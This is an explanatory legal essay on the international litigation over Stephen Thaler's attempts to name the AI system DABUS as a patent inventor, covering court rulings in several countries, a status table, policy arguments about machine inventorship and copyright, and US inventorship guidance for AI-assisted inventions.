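Thaler needed special leave, or permission, to appeal to the High Court, Australia's highest court. Justices Gordon, Edelman and Gleeson heard and refused his request on 11 November 2022 and ordered him to pay costs (High Court of Australia, *Results of Applications Listed at Canberra*, 2022). Gordon said the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions of principle Thaler wanted to raise.

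According to the Full Court's judgment, Thaler and the Commissioner agreed at the start that the alleged invention was DABUS's output and that Thaler was not the inventor. The second fact alone stopped the judges from asking whether a human had invented the container and the beacon. Some commentators write that the two sides had agreed that DABUS was the inventor, but that is not among the agreed facts listed in the judgment.

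The transcript of the hearing shows that this worried them. Patentology's *DABUS Down* (2022) quotes Edelman telling Thaler's barrister, David Shavin, that without argument on whether a natural person could be the inventor, "we are groping in the dark". Gleeson asked whether the Commissioner would argue that Thaler was the inventor. The Commissioner's barrister, Sophie Goddard, said she could not, given the agreed facts. She also objected that the question did not become a matter of public importance just because Thaler had generated it himself and promoted it around the world.

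Allens, the firm that acted for Thaler, gives the same reason for the refusal in *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022). The firm adds that the office had rejected the application at the formal stage, before anyone would normally consider who was entitled to the invention.

The judges did not endorse the Full Court's reading of the Act. Edelman said that if Thaler's facts were right and he was not the inventor, there was "a significant hole in the operation of section 15", because an invention could exist without an inventor. IPwars' *Thaler (DABUS) is donged Down Under* (2022) concluded that "some sort of question mark" hangs over the Full Court's approach. The Patent Office still has to follow the Full Court's ruling, so an application that names only a machine as inventor will fail.

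Edelman suggested that Thaler could have raised the question more easily by naming himself, since the Commissioner could then have rejected him on the ground that the AI system was the real inventor. Shavin objected that this would encourage an applicant to file a statement he did not believe. Patentology pointed out that the Commissioner would have no reason to doubt a human name unless Thaler volunteered that DABUS had done the work. Thirteen months later, Thaler did almost exactly that in Britain and lost because his explanation contradicted the name on the form.

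## What happened in Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Canada?

The patent offices of Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Canada all refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, and no court in those countries has ruled for Thaler. The Japanese case ended on 4 March 2026, when the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. His appeals in South Korea and Canada appear undecided as of early December 2026. In the Canadian appeal, Thaler again argues that the meaning of "inventor" should change as technology does, an argument that briefly succeeded in Australia.

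### Japan: the Tokyo District Court

Thaler took his international patent application into the Japanese system on 5 August 2020. He gave the inventor's name as "DABUS, an artificial intelligence that autonomously generated the invention" (translated in Okumura, *No AI Inventors*, 2025). On 30 July 2021, the commissioner of the Japan Patent Office ordered him to enter a human name instead. He replied that the order had no legal basis, and the office dismissed the application that October. An administrative review failed a year later, and he sued in March 2023.

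Suzuki's *DABUS Case in Japan* sets out Thaler's two arguments. Japan's Patent Act defines an invention as a high-level creation of a technical idea that uses natural laws. Neither this definition nor the conditions for a patent, such as novelty, mention a human being. Thaler therefore argued that the Act covers AI-generated inventions and that applicants need not name an inventor for them.

Thaler also argued that if an office insists on a human name, somebody could supply a false one and nobody could have the patent invalidated as misappropriated. In Japan, only a person who has the right to the patent can request invalidation on that ground, and nobody has that right if a machine made the invention. This is a gap in the Japanese system, but it doesn't follow that applicants should be able to leave the name out.

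The Tokyo District Court ruled against Thaler on 16 May 2024. It relied partly on the Intellectual Property Basic Act, which lists inventions among the products of "human creative activity". It also noted that the application form requires an applicant's "name or corporate name" but only an inventor's "name", which the judges took to mean the name of a human being. Finally, the Patent Act gives the right to a patent to the "person who has made an invention", and an AI system cannot hold rights.

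The last of these reasons is the strongest. The form's wording is good evidence that a company cannot be an inventor, but its drafters were probably not thinking about machines. The Basic Act is even weaker evidence, because its list describes intellectual property in general and does not set the conditions for a patent.

The judges also saw practical difficulties. According to Yabe (*AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, 2025), they mentioned how long patents should last and the "person skilled in the art", who sets the standard for obviousness. If machines can invent, a legislature has to decide whether that person is still an engineer working unaided or one using a machine like DABUS, to whom far more would be obvious. The court thought such choices belonged to a democratic process and hoped Japan would reach a conclusion as soon as possible.

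### The Intellectual Property High Court and the "fruits" of a machine

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 30 January 2025, focusing on the right to obtain a patent. According to the Japan Patent Office's summary for the World Intellectual Property Organization, this right arises only when a natural person is the inventor, and the Patent Act has no procedure for granting a patent on any other basis. The court therefore did not need to find that a machine cannot have a technical idea. Even if DABUS produced something that people would ordinarily call an invention, Japan could not grant a patent for it, and the same reasoning would apply to more capable AI.

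Thaler also had to show how the right to a patent passed to him. In Britain he had relied on the doctrine of accession. In Japan he relied on the Civil Code's rules on fruits, under which the owner of an orchard, for example, is normally entitled to the apples. Yabe reports that the court rejected this argument because DABUS was not a tangible thing that Thaler could possess and own. The British judges had instead objected that the machine's output was intangible.

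The Japanese objection looks a little odd, since Thaler presumably owns the computers that run DABUS, though his own lawyer had described DABUS to an American court as source code. Thaler's argument would have failed anyway because, on the court's reading, there was no right to a patent to pass to the machine's owner.

Thaler said that requiring a human name would encourage false entries. The judges replied that this assumed AI-generated inventions were patentable. According to Okumura, they accepted that people might name someone who is not the true inventor, but regarded this as a gap for legislation to fill. Someone who names himself as the inventor of something a machine invented, without disclosing this, could therefore still get a Japanese patent that nobody is entitled to challenge as misappropriated.

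The High Court put more weight on legislative policy than the District Court had. It said that any decision to grant patents for AI-generated inventions requires a broad assessment of the effects on industry and the economy. It also doubted that stretching the existing Act to cover such inventions would necessarily serve the Act's purpose of industrial development.

### The Supreme Court of Japan

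The Second Petty Bench of Japan's Supreme Court, with Justice Okamura Kazumi presiding, dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, two days after the US Supreme Court declined to hear his copyright case. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation that follows software law, reported that the dismissal made the High Court's judgment final. Some news reports in July 2026 wrongly presented the March decision as new. The High Court's judgment remains the fullest statement of the Japanese position.

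The government has so far responded with studies. In its Intellectual Property Strategic Program of June 2025, it did not rule out AI inventors, according to Yabe, and asked an advisory committee on patents to reach conclusions. The Japan Patent Office commissioned interviews with eleven companies and other organisations that use AI, and with five academics and lawyers. The resulting study recommended reviewing the question further and watching what other countries do. Discussions were still under way in several forums in June 2026, according to *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点* ("Nine issues concerning AI and patent law"; Nakayama, 2026).

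### South Korea

The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the Korean patent office's refusal on 30 June 2023. Korea defines an invention in almost the same words as Japan, and Thaler relied on the Japanese definition in Tokyo because it does not mention people. According to Kim (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be an Inventor?*, the Seoul judges drew the opposite conclusion because they believed that only a human mind can have ideas or create. Like the US patent office in its claim about conception, they assumed that a machine cannot think.

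The court had a better reason in legal capacity. Korean civil law allows only human beings and corporations to hold rights, and the judges classed AI as a tangible thing made up of software and hardware, so it could not hold any. Nineteen months later, the Japanese High Court treated DABUS as intangible. That didn't help Thaler either, because under Japanese law something intangible cannot bear legal fruit.

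The Seoul judges were unusually willing to discuss whether AI inventors would be good for society. They thought that recognising them might cause human intelligence to atrophy and turn patents into a tool for the few large companies able to monopolise powerful AI. These are serious concerns, but the court had little evidence for them. The human-inventor rule also does little to prevent a monopoly, because a large company can usually name an employee who worked with its AI system. The court also doubted that DABUS invented these products without human help.

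The Seoul High Court agreed with the lower court on 16 May 2024, the same day as the Tokyo ruling. Thaler had argued that lawmakers never considered AI, so judges should fill the gap. The court answered that this went beyond interpretation and that any protection for such inventions should come from public discussion and legislation. Thaler also proposed that DABUS could be the inventor while its owner or operator received the rights. But Korean law gives the right to a patent only to inventors and their successors, and DABUS had no right to pass on. Thaler appealed to the Supreme Court of Korea on 18 June 2024. More than two years later, the court does not appear to have published a ruling.

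### New Zealand

New Zealand's patent office refused Thaler's application in 2022, and the High Court upheld the refusal in March 2023. The Patents Act 2013 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention", the same phrase the British Act uses. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result from that wording nine months later. The two rulings support each other, though neither binds the other country's courts.

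### Why Canada refused

Canada's Patent Act does not define an inventor. An application must come from "the inventor or the inventor's legal representative" and must give each inventor's name and postal address. In November 2021 the patent office told Thaler that a machine cannot hold or transfer rights, but suggested he could try to fix the application by declaring himself DABUS's legal representative. He did this in July 2022, but it didn't work. In 2024 the acting Commissioner of Patents referred the case to the Patent Appeal Board, a panel that advises the Commissioner.

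The Board held a hearing in February 2025 and recommended refusal. Commissioner Konstantinos Georgaras accepted the recommendation on 5 June, in the Canadian Patent Office's *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025). Canadian law requires officials and judges to read a statute's words in their ordinary sense, in context, and in light of the statute's purpose.

The Board used dictionaries to establish the ordinary meaning of "inventor". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines an inventor as "one who" devises something new, and the Board took "one" to mean a person. That definition is not conclusive, because the entry for "one" that the Board quoted refers to "a person or being". The *Canadian Oxford Dictionary* and the French *Grand Robert* are clearer, since both define an inventor as a person.

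Thaler replied that the meaning of "computer" had changed, an example Beach had also used. He also cited a dictionary that defines "calculator" as "one that calculates", which covers both a device and a person. The Board answered, as the Australian patent office had, that there was no evidence of a similar change in the meaning of "inventor".

The Act itself gave the Board better support. If one of several joint inventors refuses to apply, or if "his whereabouts cannot be ascertained after diligent inquiry", the others may apply without him. It is hard to see how this could apply to a machine. The Board also cited rules on inventions by patent office staff and on weapons invented by government employees. These are weaker evidence, because a rule about employees would refer to human beings even if other inventors could be machines. The Board relied on the principle that a word normally keeps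 the same meaning throughout an Act.

The Board found the same assumption in two earlier cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Canada described the inventor as the person or persons who conceived the invention, and in 2008 the Federal Court wrote that Canadian case law "assumes" a natural person. Thaler objected that neither court had considered AI. The Board agreed, but thought that both had expressed the accepted meaning of "inventor". The cases are fair evidence of how the word is used, but they leave the Federal Court free to decide the question for the first time.

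### Can an old word cover a new technology?

Thaler's main argument in Canada was that a statute must keep up with "evolving social and material realities", a phrase from a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. The Board found that the ruling did not apply because it concerned the powers of courts after Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The legislatures had changed the law by adopting the Charter, but nobody had amended the Patent Act to allow machines as inventors.

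Thaler's more useful examples were about technology. An English court held in 1880 that a law on telegraphs covered telephones, and Canadian courts have treated fibre optics as "cable" and an online newspaper as a "newspaper". The Board replied that these words already described a technology or a product and the courts had only applied them to a newer kind, whereas "inventor" described a human being. Extending it to a machine would resemble extending "newspaper reader" to a program that scans the news.

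Thaler also cited a 2010 ruling that the Patent Act must recognise changes in technology. The Board read that and similar cases as concerning what can be patented, not who can obtain a patent. This distinction is persuasive and also answers Beach's use of the Australian gene case. Even what can be patented is limited in Canada, where the Supreme Court refused in 2002 to allow a patent on a genetically modified mouse.

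The Board was less persuasive about incentives. It wrote that AI systems do not need encouragement and gain nothing from a patent, but Thaler's argument was about the people who build and use the systems, who do respond to incentives. Still, the Board examined his seven supporting documents, and none showed that refusing patents would reduce investment in AI. Several described AI as a tool in drug research, and one study had found thousands of patents granted to drug companies that used such tools between 1995 and 2019. That suggests the patent system works well enough for AI-assisted inventions. It does not show what would happen to inventions with no human inventor, because the count would not identify them as such.

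### Bitcoin and the owner of DABUS

The Board rejected accession for much the same reasons as the British judges, so Thaler's lawyers looked for cases in which property produces something intangible. They compared DABUS to a bitcoin-mining machine, whose owner keeps the coins. The Board answered that the machine does not produce the coins; the bitcoin network issues them and pays them to the owner for services to the network.

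Thaler also compared DABUS to an employee, whose inventions usually belong to the employer. The Board found this hard to reconcile with his claim that DABUS was his property. It added that his theory would create a class of inventors who could never have any rights, although under Canadian law a patent right starts with the inventor. An employee may give up the right before inventing anything, but is still a person who could have held it.

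He warned that naming a human instead could be a false statement in the application, with serious legal consequences. The Board accepted that this might be true but said it was not the question before it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had addressed the issue in 2024, telling Thaler how he could honestly name himself as the inventor.

### The Canadian appeal

Thaler had six months to appeal and filed on the last day, 5 December 2025. According to Lenczner Slaght's *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025), he argues that his application is evidence that the meaning of "inventor" has evolved, because this is "the first time in human history" that machines have been able to invent. He also accuses the Commissioner of hindsight bias, arguing that it was not necessarily obvious at the time that a telegraph law could cover telephones, even though it seems obvious now.

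The hindsight argument has some force, because people often find a new use of a word strange until a court accepts it. His first argument is weaker. A machine's ability to do something new would not by itself change what people mean by "inventor", and one applicant's use of the word on a form is very little evidence of a wider change. The telegraph case also helps him less than it seems to, because the 1880 court, as the Board noted, was applying a statutory definition broad enough to include the telephone, whereas Canada's Patent Act does not define "inventor".

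Thaler wants the court to declare that DABUS is an inventor and that he is entitled to the intellectual property it creates. Lenczner Slaght think he is unlikely to get all of this, since a court that overturned the refusal could instead send the application back to the Commissioner. Elmallah, Reingold and Burns (2025), in *Appeal Filed*, expected a single Federal Court judge to hear the case in the second half of 2026. No report of a hearing or judgment appears to have been published. Whoever loses can appeal to three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal, so a final answer may take much longer.

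### India, China and Taiwan

Thaler filed a patent application in India on 5 May 2020, naming DABUS as the inventor, according to the Indian Patent Office's order (2026). The office refused the application on 15 April 2026. Intepat's *AI Inventor in India* explains that the office had two independent grounds for refusal: the invention lacked an inventive step, and the application did not meet the Act's requirement of a "true and first inventor". The IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) adds that, in the office's view, owning the system, its source code or its hardware does not make someone the inventor.

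Borthakur (2026) considers the decision defensible under the current Act but argues that it exposes patent law's assumption that creativity is human. Thaler's appeal is before the Delhi High Court. To get a patent, he would have to win on inventorship and also overturn the finding that his container was obvious. Most of the other offices that refused DABUS never assessed obviousness.

SpicyIP's *The Inventor is still Human* (2026) groups the Indian refusal with similar orders in seventeen other jurisdictions. This overstates how much the jurisdictions agree, since South Africa granted a patent, and Germany and Switzerland let applications continue with Thaler as the inventor.

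China's patent office refused Thaler's application and upheld the refusal on re-examination, according to ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule*. The office's examination guidelines expressly require inventors to be natural persons, which leaves less room for argument than in Canada or Japan. Thaler has challenged the refusal in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which had not ruled when ip fray reported on the case. In 2023 the law firm Mallesons listed Taiwan among the places that had rejected DABUS.

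### Where the applications stand

The table covers fourteen of the eighteen jurisdictions that the Artificial Inventor Project counts. "Final" applies only to the dispute over the inventor, because some offices still have to examine the inventions.

| Jurisdiction | Latest decision | Date | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office granted a patent naming DABUS | 28 July 2021 | Yes, unless someone challenges the patent in court |
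| Australia | High Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal | 11 November 2022 | Yes |
| New Zealand | High Court upheld the refusal | March 2023 | Unclear |
| Taiwan | Authorities rejected DABUS as inventor | By 2023 | Unclear |
| United States | Supreme Court declined the case | 24 April 2023 | Yes |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court upheld the refusal | 16 May 2024 | No, appeal to the Supreme Court |
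| Germany | Federal Court of Justice rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler as inventor | 11 June 2024 | Yes for the container, which still needs examination |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents refused the application | 5 June 2025 | No, appeal to the Federal Court |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler as inventor | 26 June 2025 | Yes, but examination continues |
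| Britain | High Court rejected the application naming Thaler | 1 September 2025 | Yes, the Court of Appeal refused to hear the case |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal rejected the application naming Thaler | 5 February 2026 | Yes, but Thaler has filed another divisional application |
| Japan | Supreme Court dismissed the appeal | 4 March 2026 | Yes |
| India | Patent office refused the application | 15 April 2026 | No, appeal to the Delhi High Court |
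| China | Patent office upheld its refusal on re-examination | Not reported | No, challenge in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court |

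## Should the law recognise machines as inventors or authors?

Most of the courts that ruled against Thaler left any change in the law to legislatures. Ryan Abbott wants legislatures to let applicants name an AI system as the inventor and to give the patent to the system's owner. His arguments make a reasonable case for allowing patents on some AI-generated inventions and for requiring applicants to disclose what an AI system did. They give much less support to calling the system an inventor. The case for copyright is weaker than the case for patents.

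### Can AI invent without human help?

The question matters mainly if AI can invent without human help. The Korean patent office said it could not when it refused Thaler's application in 2022. The office was describing the technology of the time, and its view is much harder to defend now.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model proved that some arrangements contain more such pairs than Erdős thought possible. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, somebody using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of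 the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. That makes it hard to dismiss as a lucky hit among millions of random attempts.

People built these models and presumably chose the problems, which a strict critic could call help, but choosing a problem is very different from solving it. Mathematicians had known Erdős's question for eighty years, and in patent law a person who only asks someone else to solve a problem does not usually count as an inventor. If "without human help" means that nobody ever built, taught or instructed the system, no AI will meet the standard, and neither would any human inventor who had been taught by others.

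A mathematical result is not patentable. American courts treat it as an abstract idea, and the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods as such. A patent requires a practical use of the mathematics. The disproof shows that AI can produce an original solution to a hard problem, but it is not a patentable invention. Producing one often also takes experiments that people carry out.

Some older examples are closer to patent law, though it is less clear what people contributed to them. In the brief that Lawrence Lessig signed in the American patent case, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues cited designs for three-dimensional microelectronic devices that the program Eurisko produced in the early 1980s, and an antibiotic that an AI system picked out of more than 100 million molecules. They wrote that AI had "undisputedly" been creating patentable inventions since 1983, but several patent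 offices and scholars disputed this.

Siemens provides a more useful example because it was not running a test case and had no obvious reason to exaggerate what its software had done. By 2019 the company had been unable to apply for patents on several inventions because it could not identify a human inventor, as Abbott discussed in an interview with WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization.

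### Would patents encourage people to build inventive machines?

Abbott and Rothman write that AI requires a thorough rethinking of which rules would have the greatest social value. By that standard, whether Thaler's campaign should succeed depends mainly on the effects of granting him what he wants.

In *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, Abbott (2016) argued that treating computers as inventors would encourage people to develop creative ones. Critics object that a computer needs no encouragement. The law professor Pamela Samuelson made this point about copyright in 1986, writing that only people "stuck in the doctrinal mud" could think of computers as authors. Abbott (2019) answered this objection in comments to the US patent office, saying that machines do not care about patents but the people who build, own and use them do. If an owner can patent what a machine invents, the machine is worth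 more, and developers have more reason to build it.

It doesn't show that the people need patents either. The owner of an inventive machine can sell its products before rivals catch up, rent the machine out, or keep its results secret. In the 2016 article, Abbott discussed the view of Judge Richard Posner and others that software developers may not need patents, because software is often cheap to develop, soon out of date, and profitable for whoever sells it first. He also acknowledged that there was no good quantitative evidence on the effects that patents for machine inventions would have.

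Abbott nevertheless expected a net benefit, because more money should lead to more inventions. But patents also raise prices and can hold up later research, as he accepted, so more inventions would not guarantee a net benefit.

The Lessig brief offers large figures instead. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues valued the global AI market at nearly $60 billion in 2021, and reported that investment in AI drug discovery rose from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $5.2 billion the next year. These figures show that AI matters to the economy, but they don't measure how much of the money depends on patents for inventions without a human inventor. The rise in drug discovery investment may even count against the brief, because it came after the US patent office refused to recognise DABUS as an inventor in April 2020, although the appeals court had yet to rule.

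Drugs are still a good reason to want some protection, because finding a promising molecule is only the start. Abbott cited a contested estimate that each new prescription drug costs $2.55 billion to develop, with less than a third of that spent before the first tests on people. A competitor who could copy the drug immediately would avoid most of that cost. The company running the trials needs some way to recover its money, whether a machine or a chemist found the molecule.

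A patent is one way to provide that protection. Drug regulators in many countries already keep copies off the market for some years after they approve a new drug. Abbott (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that this kind of exclusivity might have to replace patents in the long term.

Abbott and the signatories of the brief also warn that owners who cannot get patents will hide their machines' inventions. They can hide only some inventions. A manufacturer can keep a new chemical process secret inside a factory, but competitors can see a food container once it is on sale.

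The brief's warning that research will move abroad is weaker, because moving a laboratory would not change what its owner could patent. An American patent covers sales in the United States, wherever the invention was made. If the United States refuses patents on AI-generated inventions, it refuses them to a laboratory in Zurich as well as to one in Boston, and both can still apply in South Africa.

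### Is it more honest to name the machine?

Abbott also wants applicants to name the machine because he thinks this is accurate. South Africa's patent names DABUS, and according to Abbott the Saudi Arabian office had also accepted an AI inventor by June 2023. He worries that taking credit for a machine's work puts a person who has shown real ingenuity on the same level as one who "simply asked a machine to solve a problem". He does not think it is unfair to the machine, which has no interests of its own.

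The present rules reward people for not disclosing a machine's role, as Thaler's British cases showed, but allowing them to name the machine would not make them do so. An engineer who wants the credit, or whose promotion depends on her patents, would have as much reason as before to name herself.

Abbott's scheme would give some people an extra reason to hide the machine's role. If the patent goes to the machine's owner, someone who rents the machine can keep the invention by claiming to have made it. Abbott noticed this problem in a chapter on British law, and suggested that users might still disclose the machine's role to get clear title and avoid being sued. Some would, but not those who thought they would never be caught.

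A duty of disclosure would do more for honesty. Abbott has proposed requiring applicants to tell the patent office if an AI system did work that would make a person an inventor, and the judge in Thaler's last British case also thought a duty of disclosure worth considering. Applicants could disclose this in a separate box on the form, without calling the machine an inventor.

Abbott's argument about honesty also limits his argument about incentives. Owners willing to name a human can already get patents, so recognising machines would give them very little extra incentive. The human-only rule mainly affects owners who, like Siemens, refuse to name somebody who did not invent anything. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues fairly point out that less scrupulous owners take a risk too, because an American court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor. The risk is greatest for valuable patents,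 since a competitor accused of infringement has a strong reason to find out who or what made the invention.

### Who would own a machine's inventions?

Abbott would give the patent to the machine's owner unless the people involved had agreed otherwise. In the 2016 article he used the example of Watson, an AI system that IBM lets other companies use. He argued that IBM might restrict access to Watson if each invention belonged to whoever was using it, but would want as many users as possible if the inventions belonged to IBM.

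This rule suits Thaler, who both owned and used his machine. It looks less attractive now that most people who use AI rent it from a few large developers. If a small company used a rented model to find a new drug, the patent would belong to the model's developer unless the two had agreed otherwise. A large drug company would negotiate, but a lone inventor would probably accept the standard terms without reading them. Abbott recognised that the default rule matters most to people without sophisticated lawyers, which seems a good reason to favour the user. He cited another legal scholar, W. Michael Schuster, who argues for doing so.

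Abbott also accepted that machine inventions would probably leave more patents in the hands of large companies. He imagined Watson finding a cure for cancer and IBM patenting it. Society would get the cure, he argued, while IBM would get a twenty-year monopoly, and the government could order it to license the patent if it charged too much. How good that bargain is depends on how long it would have taken someone else to find the cure. It would be a bad one if three competitors with similar systems would have found it the following month.

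### Would machine output crowd out human work?

AI systems can produce far more than people can. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) describes how IBM adapted Watson for cooking and used it to generate quadrillions of combinations of ingredients. At this scale, a few owners might patent so much of a field that other researchers could use little of it without permission.

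Abbott considered how this might happen with antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise viruses and other targets. There are at least billions of possible antibodies, but the number is finite, so a powerful enough computer could list them all. Its owner could not patent the entire list, because an applicant has to say what each antibody is useful for. But publishing the list might prevent anyone else from patenting those structures, because they would no longer be new.

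Some projects already publish large amounts of machine-written text to block other people's patents. A rule that inventors must be human does not stop them, since they do not seek patents.

Abbott would make the test for obviousness stricter to prevent a flood of patents. Once ordinary workers in a field use AI, Abbott argues, the hypothetical skilled worker used to judge obviousness should be assumed to use it too. Once inventive AI becomes the standard way to do research in the field, patent offices should ask what would be obvious to the AI. They could check, for example, whether a standard system could easily reproduce the invention.

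Legislatures could adopt this proposal without recognising a machine as an inventor. It would also stop people from patenting whatever a chatbot suggests. But it would be hard to apply fairly. The examiner would need an AI system as it existed on the filing date, with no knowledge of the invention, and the result might depend on how the examiner worded the problem.

The proposal is also awkward for the campaign, because fewer machine inventions would deserve patents as machines became better at inventing. Abbott accepts that every invention may one day be obvious to commonly used AI, in which case nobody should receive a patent under the existing test.

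Another concern is the effect on human researchers' jobs. Abbott wrote in 2016 that if computers become much better than people at inventing, they will replace human researchers with or without patents. Yet in his 2019 comments he complained that companies may have to rely on human researchers to get patents, even where a machine would be more efficient. If so, the human-only rule protects some jobs. Whether it should is a political question, and patent law would be a roundabout way to protect employment.

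### Can a machine take responsibility for a patent?

A machine cannot sign a declaration or answer a lawyer's questions about how it made an invention, as inventors sometimes have to do. It also cannot be imprisoned for lying to a patent office, a threat that gives human inventors a reason to tell the truth.

Most of this difficulty is practical, and a new law could solve it. The owner could sign for the machine, as Thaler did in the United States, and bear the penalty for a false statement. Patent offices already accept applications for inventors who have died and cannot testify either. The law could also require the owner to keep records of what the system did, which might be better evidence than a person's memory of a conversation ten years earlier.

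The objection is more persuasive as a reason to ask what recognition would achieve. If the owner signs the papers, answers the questions, holds the patent and takes the blame, the only remaining use of naming the machine is to tell the public how the invention was made, and a disclosure box would do that equally well.

### Is the case for copyright any better?

Abbott also applies his argument about incentives to copyright. Catanzaro describes the traditional theory, in which the prospect of profit motivates human authors, who would otherwise lose out to people copying their work for free. Abbott's answer, that the right motivates the people behind the machine, also applies to copyright, but those people need the right less. Generating one more picture costs very little, and a picture doesn't need a clinical trial as a new drug does. The developer of an image generator can charge for using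 it whether or not anyone has copyright in the pictures.

Copyright also has no test like obviousness that could become stricter as AI improves. If machines could be authors, nearly every generated picture would qualify for copyright. This would do less harm than machine patents in one respect, because copyright only prevents copying. A million machine-made landscapes would not stop a painter from independently painting a similar one, though she might have to show that she had not copied.

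Artists are more likely to worry about price. Refusing copyright to machine-made work gives a film studio a reason to keep hiring human artists, because competitors could freely copy anything the studio left entirely to a machine. But it also leaves machine-made pictures free for everyone to use, which makes it harder for artists to sell to customers who only want something cheap.

Some justifications for intellectual property don't depend on incentives. One holds that people have a natural right to the fruits of their labour, and another that creative work fulfils a human need. Abbott conceded in 2016 that neither supports machine inventors. His concession matters more for copyright than for patents, because many countries protect an author's personal connection to a work as well as the money it earns.

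### What could legislatures do instead?

A legislature could treat a person as the inventor even if that person did nothing inventive. Abbott calls such a person a "deemed inventor" and prefers this approach to having no patent at all. British copyright law has had a similar rule since 1988, under which the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. Such a rule would have been easy to apply to Thaler, who made all the arrangements himself, but it is harder to apply when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third types in the request. It also gives people the undeserved credit that Abbott objects to, although the public could at least tell this from the word "deemed".

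Another possibility is to grant patents with no named inventor. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026) argues that American owners should be able to apply for such patents. The article criticises the US patent office's guidance of November 2025, which says that because AI cannot legally be a joint inventor, no question of joint inventorship arises. According to the article, this confuses who conceived an invention with whom the applicant may legally name. The distinction matters if a chemist designs one half of a molecule and an AI system designs the other, because the chemist did not conceive the whole molecule but cannot name the AI system that designed the rest.

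Leaving the inventor's name blank, as Israel and Austria allow, would avoid a false statement. But a legislature would also have to decide who first holds the right to the patent when there is no inventor. If it did so and required disclosure of the AI's role, this option would achieve most of what Abbott wants without making a machine an inventor.

Alexandra George and Toby Walsh, in *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law* (*Nature*, 2022), favoured giving AI-generated inventions a separate right, which could be shorter than a patent. *Artificial Creations* (2020) likewise proposes a reduced reward, which would go to the AI system's developer. A shorter right makes sense if machines invent cheaply, because the owner needs less time to recover the cost. It makes less sense for drugs, whose trials are just as expensive when a machine finds the molecule. It would also penalise honesty,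 since an applicant who falsely named a human inventor would get the full twenty years.

Finally, legislatures could leave AI-generated output free for everyone to use, which is roughly the present position in the United States. The law professor Ralph Clifford argued for this in 1997. Techdirt was surprised that Lessig took the other side and asked the Supreme Court for more intellectual property protection, which would shrink the public domain. When an invention would have appeared without a patent, leaving it free is clearly better for the public, because everyone can use it immediately without paying for permission. The difficulty is again with inventions that are cheap to find but expensive to develop. A machine-designed drug that no company can protect may never reach patients unless the government pays for the trials or the drug regulator keeps copies off the market for long enough.

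## What can people who use AI protect after these rulings?

People who use AI can still get patents and copyright if a human did enough of the work. Thaler's cases did not settle how much is enough, because he maintained that no human had invented the container or the beacon, or drawn the picture. The American patent and copyright offices have since published their own guidance on this, which courts do not have to follow. Britain gives copyright to some works that have no human author, though its government wants to end this.

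### American patents: the 2024 test

The US Patent and Trademark Office gave its first answer on 13 February 2024. Under the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), an applicant could seek a patent on an invention made with AI if a natural person had made a "significant contribution" to it. The Office borrowed the test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a Federal Circuit ruling on when somebody counts as a joint inventor. Such a person must:

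1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to reducing it to practice, which means making it work;
2. contribute something that is not insignificant in quality when compared with the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventor.

Examiners were to apply this test to each claim separately. According to Mondaq's *The USPTO's Guidance on Inventorship of AI-Assisted Inventions*, a single claim without a significant human contribution made the inventorship improper, even if people had invented everything in the other claims. If an engineer designed a container but left the lid to an AI system, any claim that covered only the lid would have failed the test.

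The Office also warned that a person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor of the solution. WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) reports that owning or overseeing the system was not enough either. The Office published two examples, about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and a compound for treating cancer. In WilmerHale's summary, the people in them could qualify as inventors only if they both contributed significantly to the invention and recognised and appreciated it.

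### American patents: back to conception

On 28 November 2025 the Office's new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the *Pannu* test to inventions that several people worked on. An engineer who works alone with an AI system only has to meet the ordinary test of conception.

Under the guidance, conception requires a "specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem, so a broad aim or a plan for further research is not enough. The idea must cover every feature of the claimed invention and be so clear that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The inventor must also be able to describe it in detail, or she could not later prove that she had it.

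The Office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. It relies on old cases that let inventors use other people's services and ideas without making those people co-inventors. In one, from 1853, the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether Samuel Morse, who patented the telegraph, had learned his science from books or from conversations with experts.

The comparison with Morse works when an AI system supplies information and the engineer finds the solution, but it is much less convincing when the system supplies the solution. If an expert had described a finished telegraph to Morse, the expert would have been the inventor. The Office accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" for a human who conceives the invention, but it does not explain whether somebody can conceive an invention by reading an AI system's complete design. That person would have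 a definite idea in mind, but would have learned it instead of forming it. No American court appears to have ruled on this.

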